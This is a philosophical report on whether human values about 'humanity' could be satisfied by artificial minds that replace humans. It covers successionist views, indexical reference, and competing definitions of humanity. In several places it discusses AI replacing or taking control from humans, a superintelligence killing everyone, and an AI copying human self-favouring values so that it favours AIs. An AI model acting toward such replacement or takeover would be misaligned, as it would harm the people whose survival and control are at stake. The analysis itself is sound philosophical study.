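# Whether human values that refer to humans can extend to artificial successors

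## The question and the argument behind it

Many people want humanity to flourish, their families to continue, and someone to carry forward what they leave behind. Since the 1980s, some computer scientists, investors and philosophers have argued that artificial minds could one day take over from humans, and that this could be a good course for human history. Their critics answer that a future without people cannot be what anyone meant by a good future for people. The dispute is partly about ethics and partly about the philosophy of language, because much of it depends on what people refer to when they wish something for "humanity" or "our descendants".

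In this report, an artificial successor is an artificial mind that lives on after humans or takes their place. Engineers might design it from scratch or copy it from a person's brain. Replacement means a future in which artificial successors exist and humans no longer do. A successionist holds that replacement by good enough successors would be acceptable, or even desirable.

Suppose artificial minds replace humans over several generations as people have fewer and fewer children. Nobody kills them or forces them to stop having children, and the last humans grow old in comfort and die. Ten billion artificial minds remain. Engineers designed these minds and trained them on human culture, so they know its songs, mathematics and jokes. They are conscious, and their lives go better than most human lives ever have. Would someone alive today who wants humanity to flourish have got what she wanted?

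The details of the scenario rule out objections that have nothing to do with reference. If the machines had murdered everyone, or if they felt nothing, almost anyone could say what had gone wrong. In the peaceful version, the only objection left is that the humans are gone, and it is not obvious whether their absence in itself makes that future worse.

### The reference argument

Someone who thinks she has not got what she wanted can defend the answer in three premises:

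1. Some of people's deepest values are about humans.
2. What these values refer to excludes artificial successors.
3. A value is satisfied only by what it refers to.

It follows that replacement leaves these values unsatisfied, however well the successors live. This is the reference argument. A parent's wish for a daughter's happiness works the same way. If the daughter dies and a happier girl moves into her room, the second girl's happiness, though real, does not fulfill the parent's wish.

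The conclusion is narrower than it may look. An aristocrat who wants his own class to go on ruling will find that democracy leaves his value unsatisfied, and he will be right about that, but nobody else need care. To get from an unsatisfied value to a conclusion about action, the argument needs something more:

4. People are entitled to hold and act on such values.

With this added, people may refuse replacement and work to prevent it without having to show that the successors would be worse than humans in any respect. Even then, this entitlement could have limits, just as a parent may favour her own child but may not steal a kidney for him.

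The first three premises are more contestable than they sound. One difficulty is that wanting humanity to flourish can mean wanting humans to do well for as long as they exist, or wanting humans to continue existing. In the peaceful future, every human from now until the last might flourish, which would fully satisfy the first wish but not the second. Premise 1 therefore has to be about the second wish, but people who say they want humanity to flourish seldom say which they mean.

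The other difficulty is that values can refer to humans in different roles. If I want humans to flourish, only the flourishing of humans can satisfy that wish. But when a novelist wants her books to find readers, her wish refers to herself and her books, and the readers can be anyone able to read. Artificial minds that read her books with understanding may fully satisfy it. So even if premise 3 is true of her wish, it doesn't help the reference argument, because premise 2 is false of that wish.

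### Who would come after, and whether humans would stay

Premise 2 groups together very different beings. An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, meant to preserve that person's mind. Gradually modified humans would result from people altering their own and their children's bodies and brains a little at a time, until perhaps nothing biological is left. Newly designed AI has no such link to any human body or family, but it learns human culture from training data. The ten billion minds in the peaceful future are newly designed AI, so they are the easiest case for the reference argument. An upload is much harder to exclude, because if a woman's upload *is* that woman, her wish to live on has come true.

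In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) criticises journalists for focusing on people who would build successors from scratch and overlooking a larger group who want the successors to be transformed humans, themselves included. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that "we" will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and who signed up with Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Torres argues that both groups favour human extinction and disagree only about which kind. This assumes that a transformed human is no longer one of us, which the second group would deny.

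Nina Panickssery, who writes on AI safety, draws the line elsewhere. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, she compares change within our own line of descent to the evolution of humans from chimps. She compares AI succession to a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and morally good, and they then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. This comes close to the reference argument but brings in other factors. Some of the discomfort surely comes from the sterilising, which doesn't happen in the peaceful future. The llamas also learned nothing from the chimps, whereas the artificial minds learned nearly everything they know from us. One of the main disputes is whether that inheritance makes them ours.

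Replacement also differs from coexistence, in which humans and artificial minds both continue to exist. The reference argument is not an objection to coexistence as such, since the humans our values refer to would still exist. Torres thinks that in practice coexistence would lead to replacement, because superior beings who ran the world would have no reason to keep humans, who would be useless to them and would use up resources. But their makers might have built them to care about us, or the two sides might have struck a bargain. The research group Forethought describes a bargain in which current human values govern our region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Torres may still be right, but this is a prediction about power, and someone could accept every premise of the reference argument and still reject the prediction.

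Handing over control is a further step that need not end in replacement. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should cede ultimate control of its future to a very powerful AI. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had denied that he or the company supports this, and Williams disputes the denial. Under such an arrangement, humans could live on for a million years, which would satisfy their wish to go on existing but not their wish to control their future.

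### The successionists and their critics

The idea is older than the present AI industry. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1987 looked forward to machines that would call themselves our descendants and thought we could be proud of them. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in *After The Humans Are Gone*, arguing that we should build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction, and that no other outcome would be as good for us or for other living things. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, holds that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it. These are separate claims, since people can have good reason to resist something inevitable, as they do when they seek medical treatment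 to delay death.

In September 2025, some people who hold this view met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US government policy on AI. The fullest account is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026), whose reporter, Sigal Samuel, could name only the keynote speakers.

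Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the event, asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that happens to carry it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame further if it could, and if it could experience bliss we cannot imagine. The alternative, he said, was to tie our moral hopes forever "to 23 chromosomes". Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because the AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

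Faggella and the researcher reject different premises of the reference argument. Faggella thinks we should care most about the flame, and that humans matter as its carriers, so our deepest values are not about humans, or ought not to be. This attacks premise 1, and his remark about chromosomes briefly attacks premise 4. The researcher seems to accept that something human must continue and to believe that it will, which contradicts premise 2. A person could find one of these replies convincing and the other absurd. Sutton has used both kinds. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children, whom no parent would want to be able to switch off, and when the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

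The size of the movement is hard to judge. Vox calls it highly influential, and points to the symposium's guest list and to technology investors who have praised effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible whose founder, Guillaume Verdon, professes no special loyalty to biological life. But the guests did not necessarily agree with the symposium's ideas. Some wanted to enhance humans rather than replace them, and not everyone accepted the successionist label. Public statements can be just as hard to interpret. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would count as success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to a larger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many took him to be endorsing replacement, though the post leaves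 open what happens to the bootloader.

One critic, former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Samuel's own objection, in Vox, is that successionists want a more valuable species to take our place, but value is always value *to* someone, and "we're valuable to us". The reference argument doesn't depend on this stronger claim. It requires only that some of our values are about us, and it could be sound even if other things had value from no one's point of view. Samuel also concedes that "human" has never been a static category, which challenges premise 2. If the category's boundary has always moved, defenders of the premise have to explain why it must stop short of artificial minds.

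In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) criticizes the motive instead. He charges that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge outcomes by total well-being, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

There is more agreement about the narrower case in which humanity is about to go extinct anyway. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, but that if a catastrophe were about to end it, a successor might preserve that value and pass it on. Panickssery also thinks a worthy AI successor is worth building if extinction is nearly unavoidable, but she rejects choosing a successor when humans could have continued. The disagreement is therefore about replacement as a choice, and the peaceful future is a useful test because nothing in it forces humans out.

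The best recent evidence of what everyone else thinks is a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which Teslo (2026) describes in *Building an unpopular world*. The firm asked roughly 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. Of these, 67% took a negative view of an AI-run future, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. These answers fit premise 1, but they are weak evidence for it because the questions were about control and legal standing in a world that still has people in it. Someone might dislike an AI-run future because she fears for her own freedom, yet have no view about who should be alive in a thousand years.

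### Where each premise comes up

The report first discusses premises 1 and 3, along with how a value can refer to the people who hold it. It then turns to premise 2 and considers what humanity is, what people value in it, and whether "human" picks out a species or something that an artificial mind could share. Successors produced by uploading or gradual change are the hardest to exclude, so the report tests premise 2 on them next. Premise 2 also has to hold separately for each of the three wishes. The wish for flourishing is discussed alongside the philosopher Derek Shiller's argument that we ought to make way for better artificial beings, and the wish for kinship alongside the economist Robin Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants. For the wish for legacy, the report returns to the novelist's case, which also shows how much depends on premise 3. The report then considers premise 4 by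 discussing whether favouring humans is a prejudice, and the conclusion weighs all four premises together.

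## How a value can refer to the people who hold it

Two mothers each want their own child to win the same race. In one sense they have the same wish, but they want incompatible results, because "my child" refers to a different child for each of them. If the wish for "our kind" to flourish works like this, humans and artificial minds could share it word for word and still want different futures. Judging the reference argument therefore requires knowing how a value comes to refer to anyone.

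### Words that depend on who uses them

An indexical is a word or thought whose reference depends on who uses it, such as "I", "we" or "our kind". The standard example of why indexicals matter comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess". No description of him could replace "I" in that belief and have the same effect by itself. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had seen himself in a mirror and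 thought "*he* is making a mess", he would have sped up to catch the man.

Perry's solution is to separate a person's state of mind from what the person believes by being in that state. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will check their own cart. But each believes something different, since each belief is about a different shopper.

Perry took the idea from the philosopher David Kaplan, who distinguishes the rule for using a word from what the word picks out on an occasion. The rule that "I" refers to the speaker is the same for everyone. Once the occasion has settled what a word refers to, the reference stays the same when we consider other circumstances. In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan considers a remark that a man called Paul lives in Princeton. The remark is about Paul himself, so it would still be true if he were wearing a disguise, provided he still lived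 there.

A value refers rigidly when it stays fixed on one thing or kind in every situation considered, whatever else might fit the description. Suppose a woman wants her town to preserve its tallest building, and then a developer puts up a taller one. She still wants to save the old one if she cared about that particular building, but her concern moves to the new one if she cared about whatever is tallest. Daniel Faggella's image of humanity as a torch that happens to carry the flame of consciousness treats humans like whatever building is tallest, as the current holders of a position. Someone whose value refers rigidly to humans will keep caring about them after something else has become better at carrying the flame.

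Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended Perry's point to desire. Philosophers had mostly thought that people want propositions, which Lewis understands as sets of possible worlds. To want peace, for example, is to want the actual world to be one of the peaceful ones, and wants of this kind are called *de dicto*. Lewis argued that some wants are different. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Both like their world exactly as it is. One of them could still want to be the god on the tallest mountain, and this would be an extra want, because he already has the world he wants. Lewis calls such attitudes *de se*, meaning "about oneself". A de se value is a value about oneself or one's own group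 as such, so different holders of the same value want different things.

Lewis thought that every want could be understood as a want about oneself, since wanting peace amounts to wanting to live in a peaceful world. He compared a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Someone who wants minds everywhere to flourish resembles the crusader, and someone who wants her own kind to flourish resembles the snob. The comparison concerns only the form of the two wants and leaves open which is better.

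Some philosophers think it is a mistake to give indexicals special importance. Cappelen and Dever wrote in 2013 that "the entire topic is an illusion", a remark quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, which takes Perry's side. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, answered that there are some, at least in the sense he had meant. The reference argument doesn't depend on which side is right. It relies only on the fact about the two mothers, that different outcomes can satisfy two wishes with the same wording, and neither side has to deny that.

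### Six things people can mean by "I want humanity to flourish"

Someone who says this might want any of the following:

- that minds flourish, whatever they are made of;
- that minds with certain capacities flourish, such as reason, humour and love;
- that *Homo sapiens*, the biological species, flourishes;
- that her own kind flourishes;
- that her descendants flourish;
- that this existing humanity goes on.

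The first five fit one pattern: a holder *s* counts the welfare of every being *x* that stands in some relation *R* to *s*. If *w*(*x*, *F*) is how well *x*'s life goes in a future *F*, the simplest version says that the value of *F* for *s* is

V(*s*, *F*) = the sum of *w*(*x*, *F*) over every *x* in *F* for which *R*(*x*, *s*) holds.

For the wish about descendants, *R*(*x*, *s*) means that *x* descends from *s*. For the wish about minds in general, it means only that *x* is a mind, regardless of who holds the wish. A sum credits a future for containing good human lives, and so captures much of the wish that humans continue to exist, whereas an average would give no credit for having more humans rather than fewer.

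The wish for existing humanity to continue doesn't fit the formula, because it concerns whether one particular thing lasts. It is closer to wanting a language or a cathedral to survive than to wanting many individuals to do well.

Different holders can share a value even when its formula mentions the holder. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a similar view of morality. He argues against the idea that Alice's dancing with Bob could be better relative to Alice but not relative to Bob. He prefers to attach value to what he calls centred propositions, which distinguish between people and times within a world as well as between worlds. A theory that forbids killing even to prevent more killings then requires the same thing of everyone. Likewise, a human who favours humans and an AI that favours AIs can both hold the same value, "my own kind flourishes".

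Three test cases show how the six wishes differ. The first is the peaceful future, in which ten billion happy artificial minds have replaced humans. The second is an alien from a distant planet who holds the same value as the human. The third is a woman born in 2600, in a different future where humans survived but altered their bodies so much that biologists classify them as a new species.

| Value | Does the peaceful future satisfy it? | What would the alien want? | What would the woman born in 2600 want? |
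|---|---|---|---|
| Minds flourish | Yes | The same | The same |
| Minds with certain capacities flourish | Yes, if the successors have them | The same | The same |
| *Homo sapiens* flourishes | No | The same, though this would be an odd wish for an alien | The same, so the old species and not her own |
| My own kind flourishes | Depends on what makes someone "my kind" | That aliens like itself flourish | That people like her flourish, perhaps not people like us |
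| My descendants flourish | Depends on what counts as descent | That its own descendants flourish | That her own descendants flourish |
| This existing humanity goes on | No, unless the successors continue it | The same, as a foreigner might want a dying language to survive | The same, if humanity has lasted through the changes |

In the last row, "this" refers to one particular thing, so an alien who shares the value wants that same thing to last. If the speaker instead means "the people I belong to, whoever they are", her wish is the same type as the one about her own kind.

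### Whether being indexical is what excludes AI

Whether a value is indexical, meaning that it refers to "us" or "me", doesn't determine whether it excludes artificial successors. The wish for *Homo sapiens* to flourish contains no indexical, yet it excludes the ten billion minds more firmly than any of the others. The wish for "my own kind" to flourish is indexical, but it may include them if a person's kind is, say, everyone who shares her culture and can laugh at her jokes.

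A childless woman of twenty can already save money for "my children", though the phrase does not yet refer to anyone. In every future she considers, the children have to be hers, but who they are varies from one future to the next. If she later adopts a boy, whether he counts depends on what she means by being someone's child, which is the relation *R*, and not on the word "my". A novelist's phrase "my readers" is just as indexical as "my children", and it can include artificial minds.

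Premise 2, that what these values refer to excludes artificial successors, therefore needs a claim about what *R* is. *R* could be species membership, birth, shared history or shared culture, and whether artificial successors are excluded depends on which of these it is. A critic of replacement who says only "we meant us" has not specified which.

Thinking about indexicals does help us judge whether machines would be right if they called themselves our descendants, as Moravec hoped they would. Lewis discusses Heimson, a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume believed the same thing about himself, and Heimson's state of mind might match Hume's in every relevant way, but Heimson is wrong because he isn't Hume. An artificial mind could likewise sincerely think "we are humanity" in the same state of mind as a human who thinks it. The thought wouldn't be true just because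 it was sincere, or false just because a machine had it.

A value's reference can also change over time. "My own kind" might mean the kind I belong to now, or whatever kind I belong to at the time. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke up in the same state of mind, but with mostly false beliefs, such as that he was a young man. Suppose a woman favours her own kind and replaces her body piece by piece until nothing biological is left. If she means the kind she belonged to at the start, she will end up favouring beings who are no longer like her. If she means whatever kind she belongs to at the time, she will come to favour new beings without having changed her mind. People who plan to transform themselves rarely say which they mean, though it matters a good deal to whether their present values will be satisfied.

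### What an AI would inherit

The researcher at the Worthy Successor symposium thought the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human text. If so, perhaps those AIs would inherit our values too. But there are two ways to copy a de se value, and they give opposite results.

Suppose humans hold the value "favour my own kind". An AI might copy it word for word and put itself in the place of the holder. It would then count the welfare of every *x* that stands in *R* to the AI, and so it would favour AIs, assuming that humans are not its kind. Or it might copy what humans want by it, and count every *x* that stands in *R* to those humans. It would then favour humans. In the peaceful future, such an AI would find that the beings it cared about had gone. It would regret their absence, in the sense of ranking its own world below one in which they had survived, and if anyone had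 stored human DNA it would have a reason to bring them back. (That might satisfy the wish for *Homo sapiens* to flourish, but hardly the wish for this existing humanity to have gone on.)

Neither kind of copying gives humans what they wanted. If the ten billion minds copied the words of the human value, they are content because their own wish has come true, but if they copied its aim, they agree with us that something is missing.

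*De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI that learns human values by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do. The AI observes that people care about human suffering. They might care about humans specifically, about anything with certain features that humans have, or about their own kind. The post considers the last of these most likely, because evolution would favour creatures that look after their own kind, and it would be a strange coincidence if people had considered every species on Earth and happened to choose their own. If the AI adopts "my own kind" as what it values, it will care about AIs.

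This is a good explanation of why people favour humans, but an AI that accepts it doesn't have to favour itself instead. A doctor who learns that her patient wants his own pain to stop will treat his pain, not hers. One reply to the LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from* argues more generally that an agent can care about a particular individual's welfare without being that individual. The Effective Altruism Forum post agrees that builders should not give AIs our de se values unchanged, but it doubts that they can simply replace "us" with "humans". People justify many of their values by saying they are good for us, and an AI whose values merely referred to humans would lack that justification. The post raises the concern that this would make the AI inflexible or even fanatical. That is speculative, and the doctor example suggests that someone outside a group can have good reasons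 of her own for serving it.

A better objection to the claim that neither kind of copying would do is that people sometimes want their heirs to copy the words. A father who teaches his daughter to put her family first may be delighted when she puts her children ahead of him. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, discusses letters from 1991 in which Lewis distinguishes pursuing a value from promoting it. A person pursues courage by trying to be courageous and promotes it by trying to make courage widespread. Similarly, someone might want her own kind to do well, or might want it to be widely true that creatures look after their own. A world of AIs that look after AIs would completely satisfy the second wish.

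Some people may well have that wish, but it is a strange thing to mean by "I want humanity to flourish". The father is probably delighted partly because his daughter's children are also his grandchildren, so when she follows the rule he taught her, she protects his family too. The same would be true of AIs that follow "favour my own kind" only if their kind were also ours, which brings the question back to *R*.

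### Whose dispositions make something valuable

So far the question has been what would satisfy people's values. But successionists also say that replacement would be *good*, and "we" causes the same trouble there. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan explains that, for Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, and ideal conditions involve imagining it fully. Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his theory has to answer. On Nolan's reading, the answer depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case a speaker may be speaking only for herself.

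Suppose a woman alive today and an artificial mind in the peaceful future both picture that future as fully as they can. The woman finds that she wants to want people in it. The artificial mind, which began to exist after the last human died, finds nothing lacking. If "we" means the speaker and those who share the speaker's dispositions, the woman can truly call the future a loss and the artificial mind can truly call it excellent. They don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not."

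Many people would want to add that nobody could make human extinction good just by leaving behind minds that approve of it. Rigid reference offers a way to say so. If "we" means us, with the dispositions we actually have now, then what is valuable stays the same even if our dispositions change or minds with other dispositions take over. Lewis denies that his theory makes different things valuable whenever we are differently disposed, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

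Fixing the reference in this way keeps our verdict from changing as our dispositions change, but it gives no reason to prefer our verdict to anyone else's. The artificial minds can also fix "we" on themselves and say, just as correctly, that no human disapproval could make their world bad. People in 1600 could have fixed "we" on themselves too. Most of us are glad that their dispositions don't settle what is valuable now, though Lewis could reply that under ideal conditions they would have valued much of what we do.

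Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, tries to avoid relying on a local "we". He suggests that an action is right if the agent would want to do it after reasoning from valid moral principles, and that all rational creatures who reasoned this way would share that desire. His example of a principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, you have some reason to do so. An artificial mind would be subject to this principle if it could reason, and would benefit from it if it could suffer. Smith allows that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case he might settle for a relativist theory. Even if there are some, humans and machines might disagree about replacement. If "look after your own kind" were a valid principle, every rational creature would accept it, but humans and machines would still want different futures.

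The reference argument doesn't need any of these theories, because its first three premises concern what people value, not what is valuable. The two can differ. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, objects to Lewis that someone can be concerned to have very clean and neat surroundings and yet doubt that this is of great value. A person might care about the survival of humanity in the same way. She would be right that replacement left her wish unfulfilled, but she might wonder whether that entitled her to oppose it. Her doubt concerns the fourth premise, which is about entitlement.

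### How strong the conclusion is

If the value refers only partly to artificial successors, or not at all, a critic of replacement might conclude that replacement satisfies the value less than human survival would, that it does not satisfy the value at all, or that it is no better than an empty world.

Suppose a parent wants their daughter to be happy, but she dies and a happier girl moves into her room. The new girl's happiness does nothing for the parent's original wish. The parent may still prefer a house with a happy child in it to an empty one, because most parents also care somewhat about other people's children. Similarly, a world of artificial successors might do nothing for one of a person's wishes and still be better than an empty world, given everything else the person cares about.

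If *R* comes in degrees, the natural claim is that replacement satisfies the value less. Perhaps artificial successors share our culture but not our ancestry, so they partly count as our kind. Suppose a holder gives human welfare full weight and successor welfare a tenth of that. If human survival would produce 100 units of welfare and replacement 500, she scores survival at 100 and replacement at 50, and prefers survival. But if replacement would produce 2,000 units, she scores it at 200 and, by the same value, prefers replacement. This is a problem for a critic who concedes that AIs are a little like family, because successionists expect there to be very many of them, living very well.

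If her value gives successors zero weight, no number of happy successors makes any difference to it. They could still outweigh it through her other values, such as a general wish for minds to flourish, but she would then be trading one thing she cares about for another rather than getting what she wanted in a new form. So the researcher who thinks the human spirit will live on in AIs is asking her to raise the weight, while the successionist who thinks humans should give way to something better is asking her to accept the trade.

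To conclude that replacement is no better than an empty world, she would also have to believe that nothing else she cares about gives her a reason to prefer a world with flourishing minds to one with none. Few people seem to believe that, and even Panickssery, who opposes replacement, would prefer a worthy successor to an extinction that left nobody. A critic of the peaceful future doesn't need this conclusion. The humans in that story could have gone on having children, so the alternative to replacement was a world with people in it.

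## What humanity is and what people value in it

Whether ten billion artificial minds could be "our kind" depends partly on what "humanity" means. The word can refer to a biological species, a line of descent, a set of abilities and achievements, or something like a very large society that lasts while its members come and go. All four have existed together for as long as anyone has talked about them, so people have never had to choose among them. The peaceful future requires a choice, because some of the four end with the last human and others may not.

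### Four things people call humanity

In the simplest sense, humanity is every living member of *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last one dies. This is roughly the dictionary definition. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, grants that this definition makes extinction easy to recognise, but she doubts that it is what most people mean when they worry about extinction.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is one particular historical thing, more like a family than like a kind of substance such as gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it formed. A species, on their view, began somewhere and will end, and organisms belong to it through reproduction. If birds exactly like dodos evolved on another planet, they would not be dodos.

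By this reasoning, people are human because of who their parents were, not because they can reason or walk upright. The ten billion minds have no parents, so they are not human, but this implies nothing about their abilities. Hull and Ghiselin were describing a single species, but we can extend their account to the species that descend from it. The woman born in 2600 would then be included, even though biologists put her in a new species.

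A third reading concerns what humans can do and have done, such as language, science, art and moral argument. In *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, MacLean (2025) imagines that invading aliens are about to wipe us out but will preserve the best of our work. He thinks this might console us somewhat, but that we might also be sad that the work would lose its human connection. Someone who feels both probably cares about humanity in more than one sense. The artificial minds in the peaceful future should console us more than the aliens do, since they would keep writing songs and proving theorems as well as preserving ours.

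Finally, humanity can be a collective that lasts through time. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that cooperation allowed humans to form "something greater than ourselves". Finneron-Burns takes him to mean something that, like an orchestra, would stay the same even if all its members were different people. Ord's phrase "our potential" includes Finneron-Burns, although she is forty, has no future at the Royal Opera House and doesn't expect to make any scientific discoveries.

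Whether the artificial minds could belong to this collective depends on what unites its members. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, imagines generations of humans who each start from scratch, unaware that anyone lived before them. The species survives, he thinks, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. That seems right, and it makes premise 2 harder to defend. The ten billion minds know our history and our jokes, so they are more closely connected to us than Frick's humans are. If Frick's humans fall short of humanity because they have no connection to their past, a defender of premise 2 needs some other reason to exclude the artificial minds.

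### When humanity would have ended

Finneron-Burns tests the definitions on three cases in which humans survive. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. A utilitarian who adds up total well-being would call this better than extinction, provided the survivors' lives are worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and that people who work to prevent extinction would take no comfort in the survival of a few happy people.

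In the Stupid Virus, a disease takes away everyone's ability to reason. The victims are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. In Hell on Earth, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She suspects that most people would say humanity had not survived in either case.

In her fourth case, human bodies are gone but everything else remains. Everyone uploads their mind to a machine, or conscious AI replaces us. These beings have culture, emotions and science. They live longer than we do, feel no physical pain and have more time for games. If humanity consists of reason, culture and flourishing, it has survived and may be doing better than ever.

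Finneron-Burns rejects that conclusion. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so humanity ends in all four cases. But the first three cases show at most that human bodies aren't enough for humanity to survive. Only the fourth bears on whether they are necessary, and there she relies on the idea that it may matter to us that humans are the ones doing these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. She takes this distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams.

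It also seems a mistake to make flourishing part of the definition. If the totalitarian government fell after sixty years and people's lives became good again, Finneron-Burns's definition would imply that humanity had gone extinct and then come back, whereas most of us would say that it had lived through a terrible time. When she discusses Frick, she herself notes that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or it might be what makes humanity valuable. The second possibility explains Hell on Earth, because people who hope that humanity survives are hoping for a survival worth having, and the people in this case survive in misery.

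She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. The definition alone doesn't support this, because it implies only that humanity is absent from both futures. Other values can still favour one future over the other, as they do for the parent who would rather have a happy child in the house than nobody.

### Wider definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. He thinks it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and that such a change might be very desirable. Ord's definition includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, because he cares about humans as the only beings we know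 of who respond to moral reasons. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who writes that if our successors evolved into a distinct species, that would not in itself be cause for concern.

Greaves's and Bostrom's examples both involve a population that changes over time. They are good evidence that the species boundary doesn't matter much, but someone who cares about the lineage can accept both. Bostrom's definition is much broader than his argument supports. It covers Panickssery's clever llamas, and it would cover an octopus that learned calculus fifty million years after the last human died. Ord's definition is narrower because it requires the new agents to come from us. The definition that Greaves uses with William MacAskill is also narrower, since it includes non-biological beings only if they are our descendants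 and have at least our moral status. Whether an AI can be a descendant is a separate dispute.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, shows a problem with leaving "humanity" undefined. On a minimal definition, human extinction has happened if humanity existed at one time and doesn't exist at some later time. Under this definition and Bostrom's definition of humanity, a superintelligent AI could kill every one of us without causing human extinction, because the AI would itself be intelligent and from Earth. Two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

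Bostrom has a partial answer. His definition of an existential risk also covers anything that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, so he can call the killing an existential catastrophe if the AI would then waste the future. If the AI would use the future well, he could still call the killing a monstrous crime, but not an existential catastrophe.

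### A "we" with room for our descendants

People who worry about AI risk seem to need a definition of "we" that includes our descendants but excludes dangerous AI. Sauchelli describes a future in which environmental damage turns our descendants into a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. Many people would deny that we had gone extinct. To accommodate this view, Sauchelli defines a property called H, which a being has if it is a member of *Homo sapiens* or another biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation might be ancestry alone, or it might also require the new organisms to be our cultural successors.

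H includes the woman born in 2600 and excludes the ten billion minds. But the minds may well be our cultural successors, so H excludes them largely because it requires being an organism. H doesn't depend on how dangerous something is, since a human tyrant has it and even the gentlest possible AI lacks it. If we drop the organism requirement to let in the gentle AI, we probably also let in a hostile one with the same abilities, and a takeover by that AI would then count as a civil war within humanity. Ord could exclude a machine that could not recognize moral reasons, but he would find it harder to exclude one that understood and ignored them, since people often do that.

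Sauchelli raises a different problem. Some people who worry about existential risk also expect to survive as uploads. Uploads lack H because they are not organisms, so these people can't define the end of humanity as the end of beings with H. People who think that each of us *is* an organism can accept H more easily. But suppose a poisoned environment forces everyone to replace their whole body, except the upper part of the brain, with machinery, and their bodies later become biological again. On this view, humanity went extinct when the machinery replaced their bodies, which many people would find hard to believe.

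Sauchelli allows that an AI might be one of us if it had the mental states that matter to our existence, but doubts that current AIs qualify, mainly because it is unclear whether our kind of consciousness is possible in digital form. In the peaceful future, it is possible by stipulation. Even so, being the same sort of thing as us is not enough to be one of us. An alien who had never heard of Earth might have a mind just like mine and so belong to the same category as me, but it would not be part of what I hoped for when I hoped that humanity would go on.

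Sauchelli also objects to Finneron-Burns's definition. Finneron-Burns says that human bodies matter because we feel kinship with our own kind, and Sauchelli replies that we need a strong enough reason why this kinship should matter before we base policies on it. This demand is fair, but it bears on entitlement (premise 4) and not on premise 2, since a value can refer to human bodies even if no one can justify it. People who define humanity by its capacities face a similar demand. MacLean mentions that Kantian philosophers ask why rationality, rather than the ability to fly, should ground moral value.

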